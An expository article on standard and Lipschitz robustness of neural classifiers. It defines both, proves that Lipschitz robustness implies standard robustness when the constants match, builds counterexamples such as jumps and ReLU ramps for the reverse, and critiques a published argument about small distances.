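# Standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness of neural classifiers

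## The two constraints and what they measure

Standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness are conditions that limit how far a neural network's output may move when its input changes slightly. Standard robustness sets one fixed limit for every input within a chosen distance of a given point, while Lipschitz robustness sets a limit proportional to the size of the input change. Researchers use both conditions when they train networks to resist tampered inputs and when they try to prove that a trained network does resist them. With matching constants, the Lipschitz condition implies the standard one, but not the other way round.

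Interest in such conditions goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and his co-authors showed that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify it. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter for users of the specification language Vehicle, illustrates this with a handwritten 0. After a perturbation, the digit still looks like a 0 to a person, but the network classifies it as a 5.

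### Inputs, scores and distances

Here, a classifier is a function f from input vectors to output vectors. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 numbers, and a network that classifies handwritten digits returns ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks then apply softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

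A limit on how much a network's output can change requires numerical output, not just a class name. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) therefore treats a classifier as a network that outputs a probability distribution over the classes, with softmax as the last layer.

Calling a change small also requires a norm, which assigns a size to the difference between two vectors. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the difference. For images, the two can differ greatly. Adding 0.1 to each of 784 pixels gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in L∞ and 2.8 in L2 (0.1 times the square root of 784), so a limit of 0.1 allows it under L∞ but excludes it under L2.

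A toy classifier has two inputs and two classes, with logits 6x₁ − 4x₂ for class A and 2x₁ + 3x₂ for class B. At the input (0.6, 0.3), the logits are 2.4 and 2.1, so the classifier predicts A with a margin (the gap between the highest logit and the second highest) of 0.3. Subtracting 0.1 from the first coordinate and adding 0.1 to the second gives (0.5, 0.4), where the logits are 1.4 and 2.2 and the prediction flips to B. In the L∞ norm, the input moved by 0.1 and the output moved by 1.0, because A's logit fell by 1.0 while B's rose by 0.1. If the changed input still belongs to class A, the change is an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

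The ε-ball around a centre x̂ contains every input whose distance from x̂ is at most ε. The centre is the point around which someone wants a guarantee, usually an image from the training or test data. Under L∞ the ball is a box, and in the toy example (0.5, 0.4) is a corner of the square of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.3). The specification in *Proving Neural Network Robustness* also requires the perturbed image to be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The bare definitions omit this condition, so they also cover inputs that are not valid images.

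### The definitions

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) states the conditions in logical form. Below, single bars denote the distance between inputs and double bars the distance between outputs, and y is the correct class of the centre x̂.

- SR(ε, δ), standard robustness: for every x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.
- LR(ε, L), Lipschitz robustness: for every x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · |x − x̂|.
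- CR(ε), classification robustness: for every x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then y has the highest score in f(x).

SR requires the output for every input in the ball to be within δ of the output at the centre. LR requires the distance between those two outputs to be at most L times the input's distance from the centre. CR requires only that the correct class has the highest score, however far the scores move.

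The meaning of these conditions depends heavily on the order of their quantifiers. SR(0.1, 1) first fixes a radius of 0.1 and a limit of 1, then takes a centre, and then requires every input within 0.1 of that centre to have an output within 1 of the centre's output. In LR, a single L must hold for every x in the ball. If L could vary with x, the condition would be trivial, since any finite change in output at a nonzero distance is some multiple of that distance. Each condition covers infinitely many inputs, so testing a thousand perturbations without finding a violation does not prove that it holds, though a single violation refutes it.

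Take ε = 0.1, δ = 1 and L = 10, with L∞ for both inputs and outputs. Casadio and colleagues used the same radius and the same L in their experiments, with a looser δ of 10. Setting δ to 1 makes the two limits coincide at the edge of the ball, where 10 × 0.1 = 1. In the toy classifier, the worst perturbation of size d changes A's logit by 6d + 4d = 10d, and that gives the left-hand side of both inequalities:

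| Distance from the centre | Largest output change, toy classifier | Limit under SR(0.1, 1) | Limit under LR(0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The SR limit stays at 1 however close the perturbed input is to the centre, whereas the LR limit shrinks with the distance. The toy classifier meets both conditions, though its output change is exactly at the LR limit. It still fails CR(0.1) at this centre because the prediction flips. If a different network's output changes by 0.4 when the input moves by 0.001, the change is well within the SR limit but forty times the LR limit.

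How strict δ = 1 is depends on what the network outputs. If f returns probabilities, no coordinate can change by more than 1, so every network satisfies SR(0.1, 1) in L∞. If f returns logits, the same limit does restrict the network. Casadio and colleagues used networks without a softmax layer because Marabou, the program they used to prove the conditions, could not handle one. They instead clamped the scores to the range from −100 to 100, so two outputs can differ by as much as 200, and a limit of 1 or 10 is a real restriction.

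### One centre, or all pairs of points

The name "Lipschitz" comes from a property in analysis that is stronger than LR. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the usual form, in which the best Lipschitz constant for a region is the smallest number that is at least the ratio of output distance to input distance for every pair of points x₁ and x₂ in the region. LR compares each perturbed input only with the centre, so it does not directly limit the output distance between two perturbed inputs.

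The difference can be large. Suppose f has one input and one output and is 0 for x ≤ 0. It rises as 10x until x = 0.05, where it reaches 0.5, then drops in a straight line to −0.51 at x = 0.051, and follows −10x after that. The output's distance from f(0) is never more than ten times the input's distance from the centre 0, so LR(0.1, 10) holds. But the slope between 0.05 and 0.051 is −1010, so the Lipschitz constant on the ball is 1010. A small network with piecewise linear units can compute this function exactly.

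*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives a more extreme case, the function that returns x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. It satisfies LR with L = 1 at the centre 0 for every radius, but it is not Lipschitz continuous in any ball around 0. Although no ordinary network computes this function, it shows that LR at one centre does not imply Lipschitz continuity around that centre. Wurm also notes that if LR must hold at every possible centre, it is equivalent to ordinary Lipschitz continuity, whatever the radius.

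Wurm describes SR as "ε-δ-continuity" at the centre, which is apt if one remembers that SR fixes both constants in advance. Textbook continuity instead requires a suitable radius for every output limit, however small. The function 20x is continuous everywhere but fails SR(0.1, 1) at 0, because its value changes by 2 between the centre and the edge of the ball. A function that jumps by 0.4 at the centre is discontinuous there but can still pass.

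### Where the names come from

Casadio and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in 2021 and published it in 2022 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Their aim was to identify the logical property each existing training method targets, not to invent new kinds of robustness. They matched CR with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images under unchanged labels. They matched SR with adversarial training, which trains on the worst perturbations a search can find in the ball. They took LR from existing work on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants.

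The link between adversarial training and SR is looser than this list may suggest. Adversarial training, as they describe it, minimises the worst loss in the ball, and the loss compares a prediction with the correct label. The procedure does not use δ or compare predictions with f(x̂). They introduce δ as an assumption about how much output movement a user would accept. SR seems best understood as a statement of what people want from adversarial training, and a network trained this way may not satisfy SR for the δ its designers had in mind.

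The idea behind SR is at least four years older than its name. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) defined a network as "(δ, ε)-locally-robust" at a point if, for every input within δ of it, the score of each class stays within ε of its value at the point. This is SR with the L∞ norm on the outputs, strict inequalities, and the roles of δ and ε swapped. They preferred this definition to requiring the predicted class to stay the same, because it still makes sense near the boundary between two classes, where a tiny perturbation may rightly change the prediction.

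Katz and colleagues also tested the condition on a network for aircraft collision avoidance, at five arbitrary input points with an input radius of 0.018. At one point, the condition failed for output limits of 0.01 and 0.02 but held for 0.03. At three other points, it held for all of these limits. Calling a network "robust" therefore means little without specifying the input point, the input radius and the output limit.

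The term "Lipschitz robustness" has a longer history outside neural networks. In *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014) studied simple machines that read one string of symbols and write another. They called a machine K-Lipschitz robust if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than K times that amount. This is the same idea of a proportional limit, but applied to distances between strings.

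Later papers do not all use the same terms. Wurm keeps all three names. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, call SR "ε-δ-robustness", and so do Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, who write it with L∞ on both sides. The term "local robustness" needs care because Katz and colleagues use it for both the condition on scores and a condition on the predicted class alone, distinguished only by the number of parameters in front of the term.

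### Measuring from the label

SR and LR as stated above compare the perturbed output with f(x̂), the network's own output at the centre. Casadio and colleagues point out that some constraints used in training compare it instead with the true label y, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Their example is a version of SR, but the same substitution is possible in LR, where it causes problems even though a well-trained network's output should be close to the label.

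The ball includes its centre x̂, and setting x = x̂ in the label version of LR gives ‖f(x̂) − y‖ ≤ L · 0. The network must therefore output the label exactly at the centre, whatever the value of L. A softmax network cannot do this, because softmax gives every class a probability above 0. Suppose a two-class network assigns 99% to the correct class throughout the ball. Its output is constant, so it is as robust there as a network can be. It still fails the label version of LR(0.1, 10) at every input closer than 0.001 to the centre, where the limit is below its error of 0.01. Using f(x̂) instead of y as the reference point makes both sides 0 at the centre and removes this problem.

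The label version of SR causes fewer problems, because δ allows some error at the centre. It also implies a weaker form of the proper condition, because if f(x) and f(x̂) both lie within δ of y, they lie within 2δ of each other. But it too can fail for reasons unrelated to perturbations. The toy classifier outputs (2.4, 2.1) at its centre, and the label vector for class A is (1, 0). These are 2.1 apart in L∞, so the classifier violates the label version of SR(0.1, 1) even with no perturbation.

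Casadio and colleagues argue against measuring the output's distance from the label, because this penalises a network that is robust around x̂ but wrong there. A training term meant for robustness then also pushes for accuracy, and the weights on the two goals no longer set the balance between them as intended. This objection seems right for SR and LR, which both limit how far the output moves from its value at x̂.

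CR, by contrast, is meant solely to keep the correct class on top. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists three classes to which the predicted class of a perturbed input can be compared: the true class of the perturbed input, the true class of the original, and the network's own prediction for the original. Katz and colleagues use the network's own prediction in their condition on classes. A network that classifies a particular 7 as a 1 throughout the ball therefore meets that condition but fails CR.

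## Why Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness

No input in the ε-ball is farther than ε from the centre. LR limits the output change to L times the distance, so the change cannot exceed εL anywhere in the ball, and a fixed limit of this kind is what SR requires. Casadio and colleagues state the result, that LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL), without a proof. The proof takes two lines. For any x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε:

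1. ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · |x − x̂|, by LR(ε, L).
2. L · |x − x̂| ≤ εL, because x is in the ball and L is not negative.

In the running example, LR(0.1, 10) implies SR(0.1, 1). The argument holds whatever the network's layers and activation functions, even if f is discontinuous away from the centre.

The same reasoning applies to each logit separately. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on classifiers that abstain when they cannot guarantee a prediction, gives each logit its own Lipschitz bound K and concludes that the logit changes by at most Kε in the ball. Its proof starts from a bound over all pairs of points but applies it only to pairs that include the centre, so LR would be enough. Separate bounds can be more informative than a single L. In the toy classifier, A's logit changes by at most 10 times the L∞ distance and B's by at most 5 times. Within a radius of 0.1, B's logit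 therefore changes by at most 0.5, while SR(0.1, 1) allows a change of 1.

### What the two conditions must share

The proof assumes that the LR and SR conditions use the same centre, ball and norms. If any of these differs, the conclusion can be false.

The implication from LR to SR can fail if the centre changes. The zigzag function described earlier satisfies LR(0.1, 10) at the centre 0, and therefore SR(0.001, 0.01) there. At the centre 0.05 it fails SR(0.001, 0.01) badly, since its output drops by 1.01 between 0.05 and 0.051. If x and a new centre z are both in the original ball, LR at x̂ guarantees only that f(x) and f(z) are within 2εL of each other, because each is within εL of f(x̂).

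A guarantee for one image therefore implies little about the inputs around another, and LR has to hold at each data point separately. A Lipschitz bound over all pairs of points in the input space removes the need for separate guarantees. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to have such a bound, defines the Lipschitz condition this way. A network that meets this condition with constant L satisfies SR(r, Lr) at every centre and for every radius r.

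The ball for standard robustness can be smaller than the ball for Lipschitz robustness, but not larger. For example, LR(0.1, 10) does not limit the output at an input 0.11 from the centre, so it does not imply SR(0.2, 2), even though 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Norms are easier to mix up, because papers often report L without naming the norms they used. The toy classifier has L = 10 with the L∞ norm on both inputs and outputs, but L ≈ 7.2 (the square root of 52) with the L2 norm on both. Multiplying 7.2 by a radius of 0.1 limits the output change to 0.72 within the L2 ball of that radius, but not within the L∞ ball. The L∞ ball contains the corner (0.5, 0.4), where A's logit has fallen by 1.0. That corner is 0.14 from the centre in L2, so it lies outside the L2 ball.

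### A standard constraint at every radius

The two-line proof uses only part of what LR provides. LR(ε, L) holds if and only if SR(r, Lr) holds for every radius r with 0 < r ≤ ε.

From left to right, LR(ε, L) also applies to every input in the smaller r-ball, so the same two lines work with r in place of ε. From right to left, let x be any point in the ε-ball other than the centre x̂, and let r = |x − x̂|. Then x lies on the edge of the r-ball, so SR(r, Lr) limits the change in output to Lr = L · |x − x̂|. At the centre, both sides of the LR inequality are 0.

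LR is thus a family of standard robustness constraints, one for each radius. LR(0.1, 10) consists of SR(r, 10r) for every radius r up to 0.1. This includes SR(0.001, 0.01), SR(0.05, 0.5) and SR(0.1, 1), which is just the constraint with the largest radius.

The local modulus of continuity, ω(r), is the largest output change among all inputs within distance r of the centre. SR(ε, δ) requires only that ω(ε) ≤ δ, while LR(ε, L) requires that ω(r) ≤ Lr for every r up to ε. The smallest L for which LR holds is the least upper bound of ω(r)/r over 0 < r ≤ ε. For the toy classifier, ω(r) = 10r, so the ratio is 10 at every radius.

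In *Classification of Lipschitz derivatives in terms of semicontinuity*, Maslyuchenko and Wójcicki (2025) prove the corresponding equality for functions between any two metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance). They use it to show that different definitions of a kind of derivative agree. One side of the equality divides the output change in each ball by the ball's radius, while the other divides each point's output change by its distance from the centre. A point's distance is never more than the radius of a ball that contains it, so dividing by the distance never gives a smaller ratio. But each point has a ball whose radius equals its distance, so the largest ratios on the two sides are the same.

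In *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type*, Gutev (2024) defines the Lipschitz constant at a point as the largest ratio measured from that point, and distinguishes it from the constant over all pairs of points. LR(ε, L) means that the constant at x̂, computed on the ε-ball, is at most L.

If a larger L is acceptable, it is enough to check a sequence of radii. Suppose f satisfies SR(0.1, 1), SR(0.05, 0.5), SR(0.025, 0.25) and so on indefinitely, halving both numbers each time. An input at distance 0.03 lies in the ball of radius 0.05 but outside the ball of radius 0.025, so the output can change by at most 0.5, whereas LR(0.1, 10) would allow at most 0.3. Because each radius is half the one before, the limit on the change is always less than twice the LR(0.1, 10) limit, so the whole sequence implies LR(0.1, 20). If the sequence stops after finitely many steps, the LR(0.1, 20) limit still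 holds for inputs outside the smallest ball, but inside it the limit no longer shrinks with distance.

Whether the inequalities are strict also matters a little. Wurm writes SR with strict inequalities, so that inputs closer than ε must have outputs closer than δ, but writes LR with ≤. The implication still holds for any L > 0, because inputs closer than ε then have outputs closer than εL. It fails for L = 0, because a constant function satisfies LR(ε, 0) but not the strict SR(ε, 0), which would require 0 < 0. In the other direction, strict constraints at all radii up to ε imply the LR inequality for inputs closer than ε, but not for inputs exactly at distance ε.

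### The two regions on a graph

For a network with one input and one output, each property confines the graph of f, over the inputs in the ball, to a region around the point (x̂, f(x̂)). For SR(0.1, 1), the region is a rectangle centred on this point, extending 0.1 to either side and 1 up and down. For LR(0.1, 10), it is a pair of triangles bounded by the straight lines through the point with slopes 10 and −10. The triangles meet at the point and widen towards the edges of the ball.

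The two limits coincide at the edges of the rectangle, so the lines meet its corners. The triangles therefore fit inside the rectangle and cover exactly half its area. LR excludes the two parts directly above and below the centre point, where the output would change a lot for a small change in input.

In the same picture, the standard constraints are nested rectangles. The rectangle for SR(r, 10r) extends r to either side of the centre point and 10r above and below it, and its corners move along the two lines towards that point as r shrinks. A graph that leaves the triangles at some input also leaves the rectangle whose left or right edge is at that input.

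The graph can take any shape between the lines, and can even cross almost vertically from one to the other, as the zigzag function does. A bound over all pairs of inputs would rule this out, because it requires the graph to stay between two such lines drawn through each of its points.

For a network with more inputs or outputs, the same picture can be drawn with the distance from the centre on the horizontal axis and the output distance from f(x̂) on the vertical axis. SR then restricts points to a rectangle with one corner at the origin, and LR restricts them to the triangle below the line of slope L.

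### Matching the constants

LR is stronger than SR only when the constants match. LR(0.1, 200) guarantees SR(0.1, 20) but not SR(0.1, 10), because the function 200x satisfies LR(0.1, 200) at 0 and reaches 20 at the edge of the ball. LR(0.1, 200) still sets the tighter limit at distances below 0.05, while SR(0.1, 10) is tighter beyond that.

In general, LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, δ) for all functions exactly when εL ≤ δ. If εL > δ, the function f(x) = Lx is a counterexample. The only exception is when the output range is too narrow for the output to change by more than δ, as with probabilities measured in L∞ and δ = 1.

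The table gives the δ that each L guarantees, with the same norms throughout. Brau and colleagues say networks with L = 1 are by far the most common design in work on Lipschitz-bounded networks, though mostly in the L2 norm.

| Radius ε | δ for L = 1 | δ for L = 10 | δ for L = 200 | Largest L that guarantees δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 | 100 |
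| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 60 | 3.3 |

A single condition such as LR(0.3, 10) gives the whole L = 10 column. If δ is fixed instead, each radius requires a different L, and a larger radius requires a smaller L.

The conversion δ = εL also holds when the input units change, which makes it a useful check. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 becomes 25.5 and an L of 10 becomes about 0.039, but their product is still 1. Published experiments do not always use constants that satisfy this equation. The δ of 10 that Casadio and colleagues used is ten times what their L guarantees, and *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) sets δ to L/ε instead of εL.

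### Changing the norm

An L measured in one norm can give an SR guarantee in another, with an extra factor that depends on the number of coordinates. For any vector with n coordinates, the L2 norm is at least the L∞ norm and at most √n times the L∞ norm. The upper bound holds because the squared L2 norm is a sum of n squares, each at most the square of the L∞ norm.

Suppose a network satisfies LR with constant L, with L2 on both sides, and we want SR in L∞. An input in the L∞ ball of radius ε can be as far as √n · ε from the centre in L2. The output can therefore change by at most √n · εL in L2, and the same bound holds in L∞. For the 28 by 28 images that Casadio and colleagues used, √n is 28, and for their 48 by 48 traffic signs it is 48. At an L∞ radius of 0.1, L = 1 in L2 therefore guarantees a δ of 2.8 on the smaller images and 4.8 on the larger ones, rather than the 0.1 in the table.

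This also assumes that Lipschitz robustness holds over a large enough region. If it holds only in the L2 ball of radius 0.1, the largest L∞ ball it covers has radius 0.1/28, or about 0.0036.

No smaller factor works for every network. The function that adds up all 784 pixels and divides the sum by 28 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in L2, yet adding 0.1 to every pixel raises its output by 2.8. A particular network may do slightly better than the worst case. The toy classifier's L rises from 7.2 to 10, a factor of 1.39, while the worst case is √2, or about 1.41.

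Converting from L∞ to L2 weakens the guarantee much less for image classifiers. The L2 ball lies inside the L∞ ball of the same radius, so the conversion does not depend on the number of pixels. Only the output bound grows, by a factor of √m for m logits, or about 3.2 for ten classes. LR(0.1, 10) in L∞ therefore implies SR(0.1, 3.2) in L2.

In SR, the input norm only determines which inputs are in the ball, while in LR it also limits how much the output may change for each of them. Because only membership in the ball matters for SR, Wurm can turn a question about the L1 ball, where distance is the sum of the coordinate changes, into one about the larger ball of another norm. He puts extra layers in front of the network that pull every input of the larger ball into the L1 ball and leave inputs already there unchanged. His lemma covers SR and CR but not LR, because pulling an input inwards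 can change its distance from the centre, and LR's limit for that input depends on that distance.

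## Why standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness

LR(0.1, 10) guarantees SR(0.1, 1) by the conversion δ = εL, but SR(0.1, 1) does not guarantee LR(0.1, 10), because SR allows the output to change by the full δ at any distance from the centre, however short. The implication still fails if we choose a larger L. The counterexamples below have one input and one output, with centre 0 and f(0) = 0, and each satisfies SR(ε, δ).

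### A jump and a square root

Let f(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0 and f(x) = δ for x > 0. The output never differs from f(0) by more than δ, so SR(ε, δ) holds. LR(ε, L) would require δ ≤ Lx for every positive x in the ball, which is false for every x below δ/L. With δ = 1 and L = 10, for example, the input 0.05 violates the condition because the output changes by 1 and the limit is 0.5. Raising L shrinks the range of inputs that violate the condition but never removes it, so LR(ε, L) fails for every finite L.

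The jump has to be at the centre. If the output instead jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.02, it stays at 0 for inputs closer to the centre than 0.02, and LR(0.1, 50) holds.

Classifiers contain jumps of this kind. Brau and colleagues point out that the predicted class changes abruptly at a decision boundary, so a classifier whose output is the class itself cannot be Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer. They therefore apply the Lipschitz condition to the scores. LR at a single centre can still hold when the output is the class. In the toy classifier, A's score exceeds B's by 0.3 at the centre, and this gap shrinks by at most 11 times the L∞ distance, so B's score cannot reach A's within a distance of 0.3/11, or about 0.027. If the output is only the class, coded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), it changes by 1 beyond the boundary, and LR(0.1, 37) holds at this centre. At a centre exactly on the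 boundary, LR fails for every L.

A continuous function can also violate Lipschitz robustness for every L. The function f(x) = δ√(|x|/ε) reaches δ only at the edge of the ball, so it satisfies SR(ε, δ). The ratio of its output change to the distance from the centre is δ/√(ε|x|), which grows without limit as x approaches 0. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, the function is √(10|x|). Its ratio is 10 at the edge of the ball, within the limit set by LR(0.1, 10), but at a distance of 0.001 the output has changed by 0.1 and the ratio is 100. With L = 1000, the condition fails at every nonzero distance below 0.00001.

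The square root does satisfy a Hölder condition, which bounds the output difference by a multiple of the input difference raised to a power α. The Lipschitz condition is the case α = 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Rudolf Lipschitz first stated his condition in the more general form, in an 1864 study of Fourier series.

The exponent also puts SR and LR on one scale. Suppose the output at x may change by at most δ(|x|/ε)^α. With α = 0 this bound is δ everywhere except at the centre, which gives SR(ε, δ). With α = 1 it is (δ/ε)·|x|, which gives LR(ε, δ/ε). The square-root function changes by exactly the bound for α = 1/2. For any α between 0 and 1, a function that changes by exactly its bound satisfies SR but fails LR for every L. This includes α = 0.99, although nobody would find the failure by experiment. With the running numbers, the ratio of output change to distance is 10 at the edge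 of the ball, and the distance must shrink by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, before the ratio doubles.

### A ramp built from ReLU units

A ReLU unit returns max(0, z) for an input z, and a network of such units computes a continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces. Such a network therefore cannot compute the jump or the square root, but its pieces can be very steep. For example, the ramp min(δ, n|x|) rises from 0 with slope n on both sides of x = 0 and levels off at δ once |x| reaches δ/n.

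One hidden layer with four units is enough to compute it:

min(δ, n|x|) = n·ReLU(x) + n·ReLU(−x) − n·ReLU(x − δ/n) − n·ReLU(−x − δ/n)

For positive x, the terms containing −x are 0. Up to x = δ/n, only n·ReLU(x) is nonzero, so the output is nx. Beyond that point, subtracting n·ReLU(x − δ/n) = nx − δ leaves δ. The same holds for negative inputs with the signs reversed. For δ = 1 and n = 1000, the hidden units have weights of 1 or −1 and biases of 0 or −0.001, and the output weights are 1000 and −1000.

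Wurm caps a non-negative network output f at 1 in the same way, by subtracting ReLU(f − 1), in a proof about how hard it is to check CR. Even small networks can contain a ramp. The drone controllers that Kessler and colleagues tested have six inputs and hidden layers of six, four and one ReLU units. Four units in the first hidden layer could form a ramp in one of the inputs, and the later layers would only have to add those units' outputs and pass on the result.

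The ramp never exceeds δ, so it satisfies SR(ε, δ) for every n. The ratio of its output change to the distance from the centre is n up to distance δ/n and falls after that, so the smallest valid L is n. At n = δ/ε, which is 10 in the running example, the ramp reaches δ exactly at the edge of the ball and satisfies LR(0.1, 10). For any larger n, it violates the LR(0.1, 10) bound at every input strictly inside the ball except the centre.

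The table gives the ratio of output change to distance for ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, at positive inputs. LR(0.1, L) requires every ratio in a column to be at most L.

| Distance from the centre | Jump | Square root | Ramp, n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0000001 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The ratios for the jump and the square root keep growing as the distance shrinks, while the ramp's ratio stops at 1,000.

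A ramp can also be added to any larger network that meets its SR limit with room to spare. For an image classifier, x becomes the difference between one pixel and its value at the centre, and the ramp is added to one logit. If the original network satisfies SR(ε, δ/2) and LR(ε, L₀), adding a ramp of height δ/2 gives a network that satisfies SR(ε, δ), because the two output changes add up to at most δ. Close to the centre, the ramp changes the logit by n times the distance, and the original network can cancel at most L₀ times the distance. The smallest valid L is therefore at least n − L₀, which grows without bound as n increases.

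### One function for every L, or one for each

"SR does not imply LR" can mean two things, which differ in the order of their quantifiers:

- Some function satisfies SR(ε, δ) but does not satisfy LR(ε, L) for any L. One function has to defeat every L.
- No single L works for all functions that satisfy SR(ε, δ). Each L has to fail for some function, but different values of L may fail for different functions.

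The jump and the square root each violate LR(0.1, L) for every L. Each ramp satisfies LR(0.1, L) when L = n, but no single L works for all functions that satisfy SR(0.1, 1), because any ramp with n > L violates LR(0.1, L). For example, the ramp with n = 11 shows that SR(0.1, 1) does not imply LR(0.1, 10).

Every ReLU network with finite weights has an L for which it satisfies LR(ε, L) at every centre and radius. Each layer of weights multiplies distances by at most a fixed factor, and ReLU never increases them, so the whole network multiplies distances by at most the product of its layers' factors. However, no single L works for all ReLU networks that satisfy SR(ε, δ), because the ramps are themselves ReLU networks.

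The product of the layers' factors may be much larger than the smallest valid L. For the four-unit ramp in L∞, the hidden layer's factor is 1 and the output layer's is 4n, so their product is 4n, but the smallest valid L is n.

Brau and colleagues note that standard feed-forward networks are generally Lipschitz, though the constant is usually unknown. Attention layers, which transformers (the architecture behind most language models) use to combine parts of their input, are an exception. They multiply the input by itself, so their sensitivity is unbounded over the whole input space. But LR concerns only the ε-ball, where a standard attention layer is smooth and its slope is bounded, so attention also doesn't give an example of a network that fails LR for every L.

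Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a group of values and divides by their standard deviation, comes closer. Brau and colleagues observe that its gain grows without limit as the variance goes to 0. Suppose a network feeds it the pair (x, −x). The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is |x|, so the first output is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. At x = 0 the formula divides by zero. If the program returns 0 there, the output jumps at the centre, and the network satisfies SR(ε, 1) but fails LR for every L.

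Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, the first output becomes x/√(x² + 0.00001), a smooth version of the ramp with a slope of about 316 at the centre. L is now finite, but its size depends on the constant, which has little to do with robustness.

### The argument from small distances

The published argument against the reverse implication has two versions. Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021), in *Property-driven Training*, claim that there is no value of L for which an SR(ε, δ) robust network is also LR(ε, L) robust. This most naturally means that no single L works for all networks, which the ramps show is correct. In the text published at CAV in 2022, Casadio and colleagues claim that some SR robust models are not LR robust "for any L". This is true of functions in general but false of ReLU networks with finite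 weights, including the networks they trained, which had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and clamped outputs.

Both texts give the same invalid argument, that for any fixed L one can violate the Lipschitz inequality by making the distance between x and x̂ "arbitrarily small". Moving x towards x̂ shrinks the bound L · |x − x̂|, but if f is continuous at x̂, it also shrinks the output change.

Suppose f has one input and is differentiable at the centre x̂. Then the ratio of output change to distance, |f(x̂ + h) − f(x̂)|/|h|, tends to the finite slope |f′(x̂)| as h goes to 0. If this slope is below L, every input close enough to the centre satisfies the Lipschitz inequality. For instance, the function 5x satisfies SR(0.1, 1), and its ratio is 5 at every distance, so it also satisfies LR(0.1, 10). With several inputs, the ratio tends to a finite slope in each direction, and the largest of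 these slopes replaces |f′(x̂)|.

A violation of Lipschitz robustness can even disappear closer to the centre. For example, a function could be 0 up to a distance of 0.02 from the centre, rise to 1 at 0.03 and stay there. It satisfies SR(0.1, 1), but at a distance of 0.03 the ratio of output change to distance is about 33, which violates LR(0.1, 10). Within 0.02 of the centre, the output is constant, so no point there violates the Lipschitz bound.

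Under SR(ε, δ) the output changes by at most δ, so LR(ε, L) can fail only at distances below δ/L from the centre. With δ = 1 and L = 1000, any violation lies within 0.001 of the centre. A violation occurs there only if the ratio of output change to distance from the centre exceeds L. A differentiable function can have violations at arbitrarily small distances only if its slope at the centre is at least L, and a slope above L guarantees them. To violate LR for every L, the ratio has to be unbounded near the centre, as it is for the jump and the square root.

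The argument does work if SR and LR both measure the output's distance from the label y, as they do in *Property-driven Training*. As explained earlier, this version of LR fails for every L unless the network outputs exactly y at the centre.

With the label as the reference point, even a constant ReLU network with a small error at the centre fails Lipschitz robustness. The 2022 claim is therefore true of ReLU networks under this definition, but only because of that error.

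The 2022 text recommends measuring from the network's own output, f(x̂), and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) defines standard robustness that way. The argument about small distances seems to be left over from the version that measures from the label, since its wording hardly changed between the two texts. When the distance is measured from f(x̂), the argument is incomplete without an example such as the jump.

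Lipschitz robustness is still strictly stronger than standard robustness, provided the constants match. Kessler and colleagues cite the 2022 text as having proved this. Their citation overstates what the text proved, but the result they rely on is correct.

They also say that a counterexample to the property they verified violates LR as well, but not the other way round. This is true for radii up to 1, mainly because they set δ to L/ε rather than because of steep ramps. At a radius of 0.1, their limit is 100 times the εL that LR guarantees. A straight line with slope 2L violates LR everywhere except at the centre, yet it reaches only 0.2L at the edge of the ball, far below their limit of 10L.

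### Bounded scores and rapid oscillation

A classifier whose outputs have a limited range can satisfy SR however steep it is. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two classes whose logits differ by kx. Softmax gives the favoured class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). At the centre, x = 0, this probability is 0.5 and its slope is k/4, or 1000 when k = 4000. Neither probability can move more than 0.5 from its value there, so SR(ε, 0.5) holds in L∞ for every radius and every k. In L2, two probability vectors can be up to √2 apart, so SR is trivial at every centre only if δ is at least √2.

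Clamping has the same effect on a larger scale. A score clamped to the range from −100 to 100 satisfies SR(ε, 200) even if it rises from −100 to 100 while the input moves by 0.001, a slope of 200,000.

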